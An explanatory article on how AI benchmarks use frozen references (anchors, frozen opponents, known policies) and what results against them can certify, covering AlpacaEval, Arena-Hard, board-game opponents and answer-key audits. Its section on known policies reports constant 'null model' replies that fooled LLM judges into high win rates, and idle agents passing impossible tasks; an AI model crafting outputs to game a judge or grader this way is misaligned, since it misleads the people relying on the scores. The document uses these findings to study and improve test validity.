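# Testing AI systems against a frozen reference, and what the choice of reference lets a benchmark certify

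## What a frozen reference is and what a result against it says

A benchmark for AI systems is a set of tasks together with a metric, a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track their own progress, and regulators increasingly rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) notes that, under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks will probably play a large part in showing that high-risk systems are accurate and robust. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove that supported a levelling rod, and surveyors measured other elevations from it. Many AI tests similarly measure a system against something the testers hold fixed, such as a stored model's answers, a game opponent that no longer learns, or a simulated careful driver.

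### Why a score needs a point of comparison

In *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng (2026) had AI agents manage a simulated greenhouse site for a year. An agent chooses climate settings for four compartments, waits half a year for each crop, and finally recommends one setting, which a private evaluator scores in weather the agent never saw. GLM-5.3 Flash, one of three low-cost language models in the study, averaged 29.62 euros per square metre, but that number alone isn't enough to tell whether the model did well.

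Ding and Feng therefore also scored a standard grower's setting, which used no experiments, on the same 48 sites. It earned 29.34, about the same as the model's 29.62 after a year of experiments. A numerical optimiser that started from the grower's setting reached 33.62. On the sites where Ding and Feng searched for the best policy, the best they found earned 7.56 more than the grower's setting. Compared with these results, 29.62 is poor and leaves a lot of room for improvement.

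### The terms

A *policy* is a rule, program or model that maps what a system observes to what it does or says. It can be as simple as the grower's setting or as complicated as a chatbot. The *candidate* is the system whose quality or safety the test is meant to establish. A *frozen reference* is a policy, or a store of its outputs, that the testers fix before the test and leave unchanged for every candidate. The grower's setting fits this definition because Ding and Feng chose it on separate development sites. Their best-known policies fit it less well because the search that found them ran on some of the test sites.

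*Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes references by when they are set, for programs that plan delivery routes. If the reference is the best solution anyone has found by the time of the analysis, no run in the data can beat it, and old scores change whenever somebody recomputes them against a stronger reference. If testers freeze the reference beforehand, a run can beat it, and scores from different years stay comparable.

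A *snapshot* is a dated, versioned copy of a reference, together with the settings needed to run it. For a store of best-known solutions, Rascoussier and colleagues want the snapshot to include the value for each problem, the source of that value, a digital fingerprint of the contents and the store's version. Later improvements go into a new snapshot. For a language model, the equivalent is the exact model version with its prompt and sampling settings, or a file of its answers.

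Greenhouse yields and route lengths come with a metric. Essays and advice don't, so there a *judge*, a person or a model, decides which of two answers is better. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, write the procedure out. The judge receives an instruction, the candidate's answer and the reference's answer, and returns a verdict from −2 (a clear loss for the candidate) through 0 (a tie) to 2 (a clear win). To get a *win rate*, testers drop the distinction between clear and slight and count a tie as half:

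win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

The win rate depends partly on the judge. If the judge is a language model and its maker updates it, the win rate can change even though the candidate and the reference are the same.

### Four roles

A frozen reference can be a comparator, which does the same tasks as the candidate but separately. A judge or a metric then compares their outputs. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two popular chatbot tests, compare every model's answers with those of one reference model, which the literature calls an anchor. Since the anchor's answers don't depend on the candidate, testers can generate them once and store them.

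A frozen reference can also be an opponent or partner in the same episode. Stored outputs aren't enough in that case, because the reference has to respond to whatever the candidate does, so the testers freeze its policy and let its behaviour vary. In *Faynt* (2026), agents trained for the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee* play fourteen frozen releases of another program, Slippi-AI. Some of those releases had already informed the choice of training run and checkpoint, so they were not entirely new opponents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent games, covers partners as well. Candidates share a game with background bots that they never met in training, and the score is the candidates' average return. When the bots are in the majority, the test is often whether a newcomer can pick up their conventions.

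In its third role, the reference is itself a candidate. Testers run a policy they already understand through the whole test, as Ding and Feng did with the grower's setting, and look at its score. They learn as much about the test as about any system. The roles can overlap, since the same grower's setting then served as a comparator for the language models.

Finally, a reference can be the standard of acceptable performance. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving task for part of a trip. It forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the regulation determines which collisions are preventable by simulating a "skilled and attentive human driver". In the original rule, the simulated driver could only brake fully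 or not react, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. If that driver avoids the accident, the automated system must avoid it as well; if not, the system only has to soften the impact. For conditions that the rule does not spell out, the regulation's text, available in the legal database Lexploria, falls back on what "a competent and careful human driver" could do. A simulation with fixed parameters is a frozen reference, but that phrase is not, because two assessors may picture different drivers.

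Some methods of training language models use a penalty term to keep the new model from drifting too far from an older one. The older model is also called a "reference model", but it isn't used for testing.

### What it means to certify

From here on, to *certify* means to support a stated claim about the candidate at a stated error rate, given the test's conditions.

The claim has to include its threshold. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to, and that a statistical test then put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. They call the first step a normative act. Testing cannot supply the acceptable probability, and a certificate that omits it has no definite meaning.

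The error rate matters because a good result can come from luck. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of getting through StrongREJECT, a safety test with 313 prompts, without a single harmful output. A clean run still puts an upper bound on the harm rate. For example, zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts supports the claim that the rate is below 0.57%, at 95% confidence, if the prompts amount to independent trials.

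With a frozen reference in the test, the claim may be that the candidate is

- better than the reference;
- not much worse than the reference, where somebody has said how much is "much";
- above or below other candidates in a ranking;
- robust against any opponent, including one that sets out to beat it;
- fit for a particular use.

People often move from one of these to another without noticing, so it is worth running a single result through all of them.

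### One result, five claims

Suppose a candidate wins 700 of 1,000 comparisons against a frozen reference, with no ties, for a win rate of 70%. If the 1,000 prompts are independent draws from a larger population, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%. If the testers instead used 500 prompts and judged each pair of answers twice with the order swapped, the verdicts would not all be independent. The two verdicts on a prompt would mostly agree, and in the worst case the interval would widen to 66–74%.

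The candidate is better than the reference, since equal quality would mean a win rate of 50%, which lies far outside either interval. This conclusion applies only to this judge, this population of prompts and this snapshot of the reference, and only if the test ran as intended. Rascoussier and colleagues treat a beaten reference as a diagnostic and not as a certificate, because the cause may be a real improvement, a stale reference, mismatched problems or a defect. Similarly, testers might see a 70% win rate here if the reference's stored answers had lost their last paragraphs.

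It then follows that the candidate is *not much worse*. This claim is more useful when the result is closer. Suppose the testers will accept any win rate above 45%, and the candidate wins 490 of 1,000. The interval is about 46% to 52%, which does not show that the candidate is better but does show that it is not much worse, since the whole interval is above 45%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses a rule of this form. A candidate is a confirmed hit if its lower confidence bound is at least −ε, where ε is the tolerated shortfall, and a confirmed miss if its upper bound is below −ε. Otherwise it stays undecided.

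Both claims are limited because a win rate counts losses without weighing how bad they are. On the five-point scale, 700 slight wins and 300 clear losses average +0.1, close to a draw. If the 300 losses include dangerous answers, "not much worse" may be false in the sense a buyer cares about, and the testers would need a separate measure of severity to find out.

For a *ranking*, suppose a second candidate wins 650 of 1,000 comparisons against the same reference. The two results alone don't establish that the first candidate would beat the second. Transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C) doesn't help, because both candidates beat the reference. The conclusion needs a stronger assumption, such as the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single strength and derives every win rate from the difference between two strengths. Under that model, the first candidate should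 win about 56% of direct comparisons. Real systems may not fit the model, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that rankings were highly sensitive to which model served as the reference.

When two models are compared through a reference, a prompt is informative only if the models get different verdicts against it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one model comes out ahead on 55% of the informative prompts, it takes 617 of them to tell reliably which model is better. With the most informative of the 22 references they tried, that meant 1,012 prompts in all. So 1,000 comparisons are far more than enough to tell whether a model beats the reference, but may be too few to rank two closely matched models.

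A good result against a frozen reference does not establish *robustness against any opponent*. For example, if the reference plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing scissors 70% of the time and paper the rest, a candidate that always plays rock will win about 700 games in 1,000. But an opponent that always plays paper will beat this candidate every time. The candidate has high exploitability, meaning that the best possible response gains far more against it than against perfect play. More games against the same reference would never reveal this. To certify robustness, testers need to search for strong opponents or prove a result that covers all of them.

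*Fitness for a use* is the claim furthest from the data. A win rate is relative, so if the reference answers most medical questions wrongly, a candidate can win 70% of the time and still be wrong on most of them. Even against a good reference, a high win rate supports a claim of fitness only if the prompts resemble real users' requests, the judge prefers answers that meet those users' needs, and the system on sale behaves like the one tested. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that separate evidence for each condition doesn't add up to evidence of fitness, because one study may measure a bare model on set questions and the next a finished product whose output a lawyer has reviewed. In his example, vendors of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them, but a later preregistered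 evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

No win rate is high enough to close this gap by itself. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes a similar point about accuracy. It holds that there is no universal threshold, and that an assessor has to justify the evidence in light of the claim, the severity of errors, whether anyone can reverse them, and the available alternatives. A 70% win rate may be ample for a tool that suggests email titles, but for one that suggests drug doses it is very little evidence until somebody has examined the other 30% of cases.

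There are four views on how to choose and use a frozen reference. People who hold the first want a single reference that stays the same for everybody. Those who hold the second would rather run policies of known quality through the test as candidates. Those who hold the third want a pool of opponents or a search for the worst one, and those who hold the fourth let the reference define acceptable performance. They disagree about whether a result against one reference predicts the results of other comparisons, whether anyone can keep a reference the same, and what decision a pass supports.

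## The case for one frozen reference

People who build chatbot tests around a single reference mostly want a test that developers can run often. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) write in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the post that introduced Arena-Hard, that developers generally use benchmarks for model selection, "not ground truth certification of performance". A developer with ten versions of a model may need to know by tomorrow which one to keep. For that job, a single reference costs little to run, gives scores that testers can put in the same table as last year's, and makes the comparison depend somewhat less on luck.

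### Cost

Suppose testers have 50 models and 500 prompts. If a judge compares each model's answers with those of an anchor from outside the group, it makes 50 × 500 = 25,000 comparisons. Comparing every model with every other means 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 612,500 comparisons, or 24.5 times as many. For M models the ratio is (M − 1)/2, so it grows with the number of models. A 51st model adds 500 comparisons if there is an anchor and 25,000 if it must be compared with every other model.

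Testers can store and reuse every model's answers whether they compare models with a frozen reference or with each other, so the reference saves money on judging. *AlpacaEval*'s own documentation on PyPI, the public index of Python software, lists human judgments at $300 and about ten hours per 1,000 comparisons, and the first GPT-4 judge at $13.60 and 24 minutes. At those prices, with 500 comparisons per pair of models, comparing 50 models with one reference would cost $7,500 with human judges or $340 with GPT-4. Comparing all pairs would cost $183,750 or $8,330.

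Comparing every pair of models is the alternative that takes the most work, and testers could judge a sample of pairs instead. Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, works this way. But judging a sample still requires other people's models. With a frozen reference, a company needs only a public file of the reference's answers to test an unreleased model in private.

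### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work

AlpacaEval dates from May 2023. Its 805 instructions come from several public collections of chatbot requests. The developers ran the anchor on all of them once and published its answers. Anyone with a new model runs it on the same instructions. The software then pairs each new answer with the stored one and asks a judge model which is better, shuffling the order because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. In the original version the judge was GPT-4, and each instruction counted as a win, a loss, or half a win if the two answers were identical. The software reports the average over the 805 instructions as the win rate, with a standard error.

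Version 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and counts fractional wins instead of whole ones. The judge outputs a single token to indicate the better answer, and the software uses the probability the judge assigned to each option. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to the candidate's answer, the candidate gets 0.7 of a win. A run costs under $10, according to the documentation.

Judges also like long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how much this matters by changing the instructions to GPT-4 Turbo, which by then was also the anchor. When they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of comparisons against its own stored answers. When they told it to be concise, it won 22.9%. Their remedy is a regression that explains the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing)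 by adding up

- the candidate's strength minus the anchor's;
- an effect of the difference in length between the two answers;
- an effect of the particular instruction.

They then set the difference in length to zero and compute the win rate from the other two terms. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% under the same two instructions, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

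Arena-Hard followed in April 2024, with harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe how they chose its 500 prompts from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. Software grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics, and a language model scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as whether it was specific or required domain knowledge. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics.

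The first anchor was GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the model's answer with the anchor's on a five-point scale. It judges every prompt twice, swapping the order of the two answers, so each model gets 1,000 verdicts. A clear loss counts more than a narrow one. The software fits a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and turns the fitted strength into a win rate against the anchor. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the calculation on 100 random resamples of the verdicts. The anchor scores exactly 50, with no interval.

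Li and colleagues tried Arena-Hard on 20 well-known models. The two models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap for 87.4% of the pairs, compared with 85.8% on Chatbot Arena, where each model had answered more than 10,000 prompts from human voters. An Arena-Hard run cost $25. Arena-Hard scored 89.1% for agreement with the human votes, on a scale where 100% means that the test always confidently picks the same winner as the votes and −100% means that it always confidently picks the other model.

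That is strong evidence that, for those 20 models, the $25 test was a decent substitute for a very expensive one. But the anchor alone doesn't explain the result. When Li and colleagues kept the prompts and the anchor but made Claude 3 Opus the judge, agreement fell to 66.7%.

### Less noise from the same runs

The statistical argument for a frozen reference is easiest to see where scores are plain numbers. Let A be the candidate's score on one run and R the reference's. A run might be a year in a simulated greenhouse or a hand of poker, and part of any score is luck. Testers care about the difference A − R, and its variance is

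Var(A − R) = Var(A) + Var(R) − 2Cov(A, R)

The last term comes from squaring the difference between the scores. Let *a* and *r* be the two scores minus their respective averages. The difference between the scores then deviates from its own average by *a* − *r*, and (*a* − *r*)² = *a*² + *r*² − 2*ar*. Averaging over many runs turns the squares into variances and the product *ar* into the covariance.

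Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. If the candidate and the reference run on separate seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a simulation's random events), their luck is unrelated, so the covariance is zero and the difference has a variance of 200. If they run on the same seeds, a sunny year or a good hand helps both, so their scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 0.8 × 10 × 10 = 80, and the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40. Averaging over *n* runs divides the variance by *n*, so to get a standard error of 1, testers need 200 runs on separate seeds but only 40 on shared ones.

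When the candidate's and the reference's scores have the same standard deviation, sharing seeds multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 minus the correlation between the scores. Sharing seeds saves no runs if the correlation is zero. It requires more runs if the correlation is negative, which could happen if the candidate does well in the conditions where the reference does badly.

Testers can run any two policies on the same seeds, whether or not either is frozen. If the reference is frozen, they can run it on the 40 seeds once and reuse the results, so after that they only have to run each later candidate on those seeds.

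In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained an agent to take advantage of weak players in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, and compared it with a fixed strategy very close to perfect play. Both faced the same opponents and, through shared random seeds, the same deals. Each hand had its own seed, so the cards still matched after the two had played a hand differently. Against an opponent that raised recklessly, the agent won 0.839 big blinds (the game's betting unit) per hand and the fixed strategy won 0.018, a gain of 0.821 with a 95% margin of 0.074. Against an opponent that called slightly too often, the agent did worse than the fixed strategy by 0.171, with a margin of 0.025. Without the comparison, it would be hard to tell how much of either result came from the cards.

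In chatbot tests, the prompts serve the same purpose as the seeds. Every candidate answers the same prompts and is compared with the same stored answers, so if the anchor answered prompt 17 badly, every candidate gets the same easy win there. Sharing prompts can remove a lot of noise, because most of it seems to come from the choice of prompts. When Li and colleagues had their judge score one model's answers three times, the win rates were 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%, while the confidence interval for that model was more than 2 points either way.

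The AlpacaEval developers found that 150 prompts were enough for a paired test to distinguish 74 of the 78 model pairs they tried. However, those models ranged from very weak ones to GPT-4, and distinguishing two models of similar quality takes far more prompts.

### How one anchor can rank everyone

If scores are amounts, such as money or poker chips, the reference cancels out when testers compare two candidates, because (A − R) − (B − R) = A − B. Any reference would therefore give the same ranking. Win rates don't subtract this way. If A beats the reference 80% of the time and B beats it 60% of the time, the 20-point gap is not the rate at which A would beat B.

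The Bradley–Terry model supplies an answer. For positive strengths *s*, it puts the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The odds of A beating B, meaning the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss, are then s_A / s_B. (The strengths whose differences determine win rates are the logarithms of s_A and s_B.) Only ratios matter, so testers may set the anchor's strength to 1, which makes every other model's strength equal to its odds of beating the anchor. A beats the anchor 80% of the time, so its strength is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. B beats it 60% of the time, so its strength is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A should therefore beat B with probability 4 / (4 + 1.5), or about 73%.

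The first Arena-Hard leaderboard has a pair of models close to this example. GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.6 and Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4, which correspond to odds of about 4.7 and 1.5. The ratio of those odds gives GPT-4 Turbo a predicted win rate of 76% in a direct match. The prediction is approximate because Arena-Hard's scores give extra weight to clear losses.

In this way, 50 measured win rates give a prediction for each of the 1,225 pairs. The predictions are a little less precise than direct tests. With 1,000 independent comparisons against the reference for each of A and B, the 95% interval around the predicted 73% runs from about 69% to 77%. If A won 73% of 1,000 direct comparisons with B, the interval would run from about 70% to 75%. Most testers would accept that loss of precision to run 50 tests instead of 1,225.

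The prediction assumes that one number per model accounts for its results against every other model. The odds of A against B must then equal the odds of A against the anchor times the odds of the anchor against B, here 4 × 1/1.5. This assumption is stronger than transitivity, which would only require the favourite to stay the favourite. It would fail if, for example, A were especially good at prompts that the anchor handles badly, because A would then look stronger against the anchor than against other models. Evidence that rankings change with the choice of anchor is a reason to doubt that the assumption holds for chatbots.

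Both tests rely on the assumption to some extent. The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval has the same form as Bradley–Terry with two extra terms, and the PyPI page lists the ability to predict a model's win rate against a different anchor as a benefit. In Arena-Hard, every verdict involves the anchor, so in a plain Bradley–Terry fit each model's strength depends only on its own verdicts, and converting that strength back into a win rate returns the weighted win rate the testers started with. The data also contain no matches between two candidates that could contradict the Bradley–Terry model, so testing the assumption requires other comparisons.

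### A frozen opponent in board games

Researchers who train game-playing programs use a fixed reference for much the same reasons, but as the candidate's opponent. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) examines how fast different training methods learn five board games: Animal Shogi, Gardner Chess, Hex, Othello and Go on a 9×9 board. The opponents were trained networks that come with Pgx, a software library of game simulators.

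At intervals during training, each candidate plays 1,024 matches against the Pgx opponent for that game. The opponent samples its moves from its policy, while the candidate always plays the move it rates highest. Neither side uses search in the matches for the learning curves. With 1,024 independent matches, the standard error of a 50% win rate is 1.6 percentage points. This reflects only chance within the matches, and training the same method again might produce a better or worse player, so Ota and colleagues trained each method three times and reported the spread.

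The paper's main result depends on the opponent staying the same. Its method, KLENT, reached an average win rate of 50% after 75 million simulator steps, a quarter of the 300 million needed by Gumbel AlphaZero, which plans by searching through possible moves. If the opponent had kept learning, the two methods would have reached 50% against different opponents, and the ratio would mean little.

A frozen opponent also avoids more match-ups when testing policies than when testing chatbots, because every point on a learning curve is another policy to test. Six methods with three training runs each and, say, 20 checkpoints per run make 360 policies. Testing them against a frozen opponent takes 360 match-ups, compared with 64,620 if every policy played every other.

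A fixed opponent is not always available, however. Pgx has no trained network for Go on the full 19×19 board, so Ota and colleagues used one from another project, ELF OpenGo. A 50% win rate against that network is a different standard from a 50% win rate on the small board.

### Scores over time, and what happened when the anchors changed

With a frozen reference, adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. Dubois and colleagues designed their regression to preserve this property. They estimate each instruction's difficulty once, from all the models they have, and then fit each model separately. Re-estimating the difficulties whenever a model arrives would be more accurate, but they didn't think it was worth changing the whole leaderboard each time.

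Changing the judge can still affect scores substantially. On Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 46.8 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 63.6 with Claude 3 Opus.

Both tests have nevertheless changed their anchors. AlpacaEval began with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. On 3 January 2024 its developers replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo to make the test harder and better reflect the current state of the art, according to the PyPI page. By then GPT-4 was beating the old anchor 95.3% of the time (standard error 0.7 points).

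This was a problem because a substantial improvement over GPT-4 would raise the score only slightly. GPT-4's win rate of 95.3% corresponds to odds of about 20. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a new model that beat GPT-4 in 60% of direct comparisons would have odds 1.5 times as high, about 30, and would score 96.8% against text-davinci-003. That gain of 1.5 points is only about twice the standard error. If the anchor were as good as GPT-4, the same improvement would raise the score from 50% to 60%, a gain of nearly six standard errors on 805 prompts.

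After the change, GPT-4's win rate fell from 95.3% to 23.6%. The developers changed the judge on the same day, so the drop isn't due to the anchor alone. When length control became the default on 12 March 2024, GPT-4's score rose to 38.1%. The same model therefore had three headline scores on AlpacaEval within a year, and someone who compared the first with the third would conclude that it had got much worse.

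The developers kept the old leaderboard, with its scores unconverted, next to the new one, and a setting in the software restores the old anchor and judge. PyPI still offers an earlier release in which text-davinci-003 is the only reference. Readers can look up both scores for any model that is on both leaderboards. The developers ask contributors for their models' answers as well as their scores, so they can have old answers judged against a new anchor without rerunning the models, which helps once a company has retired a model.

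With a stronger reference, the scores of weak models crowd together near zero, as those of strong models had near 100% with the weaker reference. Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 26.5% against text-davinci-003 but 2.6% in version 2 before length control.

The evidence that Arena-Hard changed its anchor is less direct. Li and colleagues said at the launch that they hoped to upgrade the test frequently. Version 2 seems to use o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, as an anchor. A GitHub summary of code changes to an NVIDIA toolkit that runs the test lists updated o3-mini settings for version 2. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a table of published results, also shows o3-mini at exactly 50, the score an anchor gets by definition. DeepSeek R1 has 57.4 and Qwen3-32B has 44 in the same table. These results date from September 2025, so the change had happened by then.

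Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page still has the verdicts for 72 models against the first anchor, GPT-4-0314, on the original 500 prompts. But its scores don't match the original leaderboard. GPT-4 Turbo has 68.5% in the Stanford record and 82.6 on the April 2024 leaderboard, and Claude 3 Opus has 55.9% and 60.4. This is probably mainly because the scoring rules differ. The Stanford record places each verdict on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the average, so a narrow win earns only part of a point, while the leaderboard uses the weighted Bradley–Terry fit. Comparing a new model with these old ones therefore requires the original scoring code as well as the anchor's answers.

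## The case for running known policies as candidates

Arena-Hard's anchor scores exactly 50 by definition. It would score 50 even if the judge picked winners at random, so its score can't be used to check whether the test works. Some researchers would therefore run a frozen policy as the candidate. If they already know how good the policy is, they know roughly what it should score, and a very different score suggests a fault in the test.

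Testers can run three checks of this kind:

- a policy that does nothing or acts at random should fail;
- a solution that somebody has verified should pass;
- policies whose order of quality the testers know should come out in that order.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) included the first two in their checklist for tests of AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They ask developers to provide an automatic solver for the tasks and to report the scores of trivial agents. The checklist separates two conditions for a sound test. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability in question. *Outcome validity* means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent succeeded.

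### A policy that should fail

τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and some of its requests are impossible on purpose. If a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database is the same afterwards. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database the same. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

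The impossible requests are reasonable tasks, since real customer-service staff have to turn people down. But the grader scores an agent that did nothing the same as one that looked up the ticket rules, which makes the overall score hard to interpret. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 airline tasks, of which 38 are impossible. It could have completed anywhere from 22 of the 62 possible tasks (35%), if it passed all the impossible ones, to 60 (97%), if it passed none of them. Reporting the two groups separately would show how many possible tasks it completed.

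*WorkBench* (2024), a set of simulated office tasks, reports results separately for tasks that require an action and tasks that don't. In 122 of its 690 tasks, the agent should do nothing, for example because the condition for scheduling a meeting isn't met. One agent got 77% of these right but only 2% of the tasks that required an action, for an overall accuracy of 16%. If the grader accepts inaction on all 122, an agent that never did anything would have scored 17.7%.

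A policy that ignores the questions can still score above zero. On a quiz with four options per question, guessing at random or always answering B should get about 25%. If always answering B gets 40%, the correct answers are unevenly spread across the options, and a candidate could gain marks from the pattern without knowing the subject.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, ran constant policies on chatbot tests. These "null models" return the same text whatever the instruction, so a sensible judge would almost never prefer them to a real answer. Yet on version 2 of AlpacaEval, the most successful null model had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model on the leaderboard. Its reply was short, and the correction for length raised its win rate from 76.9%. A similar reply scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, where the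 best verified model had 82.6. On MT-Bench, in which a judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without a reference, another scored 9.55.

These figures are from 2024, when the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Zheng and colleagues prepared the replies on the assumption that they couldn't see the benchmarks' instructions, so keeping the instructions secret would not have prevented the result. They also tried ordinary constant replies, including some that praised themselves, and these won less than 1% of the time. A tester who tried only one of those would have concluded that a constant reply couldn't do well on AlpacaEval. A trivial policy's score is therefore only a lower bound on what a candidate can score without the intended ability.

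### A solution that should pass

If a verified solution passes, the task is possible and the grader accepts at least one right answer. If it fails, the task may be impossible, the grader may reject good work, or the solution may depend on something the test environment doesn't provide.

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) had to separate these causes when they studied how coding agents perform under security restrictions common in companies. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest setting limits internet access to a fixed list of sites, makes most of the file system read-only and withholds administrator rights. In this setting, they replayed the benchmark's own reference solution to every task.

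Of the 89 solutions, 50 passed unchanged and 39 failed. For 32 of the failures, Davidovich and colleagues wrote a new solution that respected the restrictions, so those tasks were still possible. The remaining seven tasks are impossible as worded, so testers can't learn anything about an agent's ability from its failure on them. Six require the agent to put files in places that are now read-only, and one needs a file from a blocked site.

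In five of the 32 cases, the new solution passed only after a repair to the grader. One task asks for a build of SQLite, a database program. Agents built it in the folder the task named, but the grader didn't check that folder, so none of 36 attempts passed under the restrictions. With the repaired grader, 80.6% passed, compared with 97.2% in the unrestricted setting. The repairs also raised a second task from zero to 19.4% and made no difference to the other three. Davidovich and colleagues only added locations for the grader to check, and they used the same repaired grader in every setting.

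These replays change how one reads the agents' results. On all 89 tasks, the strictest setting lowered the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5 by 18.3 percentage points and that of Grok 4.5 by 7.1. On the 82 solvable tasks, the losses were 13.5 and 2.4 points. The impossible tasks therefore accounted for nearly five points of each loss, which was most of the loss for Grok 4.5.

The replays also predicted where the agents would have trouble. Across twelve agents, success fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked. On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Testers can sort the tasks into these two groups before running any agents.

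Replaying a reference solution is a weak check if the same program produced the answer key. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. In one of them, RuleArena Tax, a program computes the reference answers by working through a tax form. The form says to subtract line 21 from line 18 and enter zero if the result is zero or less. In one case the result was −1,090, and the program kept it instead of entering zero. The answer key therefore listed a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703, and a model that answered $703 got no credit.

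Restoring the zero changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai then rescored the stored responses of three models without running the models again:

| Model | Accepted answers, original key | Accepted answers, corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

The order of the models stayed the same, but the gap between Haiku and Gemma shrank from 14 cases to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

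Rerunning the reference program would not have revealed the error, since it would have produced −387 again and matched the key. When Xiao and Cai reran the valuation code of OpenExempt, a benchmark on which property a debtor can protect from creditors, they got the published values back, including some that contradicted a later part of the benchmark. In a tax case from DeonticBench, the reference program counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer, and the two errors cancelled to give the correct exemption of $4,000. To verify a solution, someone has to derive it independently from the rules and check the steps as well as the total.

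Submitting the answer key as a candidate can still expose a faulty grader. One set of LegalBench tax questions has a scoring formula that rejects every answer when the correct amount is zero. Four of the 96 questions have zero as the answer, so even a perfect copy of the key would score at most 92. This check could have missed a worse fault, which is that the scorer also deletes decimal points. It read one model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713, but the stored answer to that question was in whole dollars and would have passed. After Xiao and Cai corrected both faults, the three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

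### Policies in a known order

A benchmark might fail every idle agent and pass every perfect solution, yet give nearly random scores to everything in between, where most candidates are. Testers check for this by running policies of intermediate quality whose ranking they already know.

SlowLab, the simulated greenhouse benchmark, has a set of known policies to run as candidates: the grower's setting (29.34 euros per square metre), the numerical optimiser (33.62) and the best-known policies. The optimiser tries variations on the grower's setting and recommends only settings it has tried, so it should do better than the grower's setting. Its lead is 4.28 euros, with a 95% interval of 3.62 to 4.84. Ding and Feng searched for the best possible policies on only eight of the 48 test sites. On those eight, the best-known policies beat the grower's setting by 7.56 euros and the optimiser beat it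 by 4.83.

All three ranked in the expected order, with room above and below a competent method. The top place is the least informative, because Ding and Feng found those policies by searching for high scores. Repeating the search gave results that differed by 1.63 euros once and 2.05 another time, so 7.56 is only a rough lower bound on the room for improvement.

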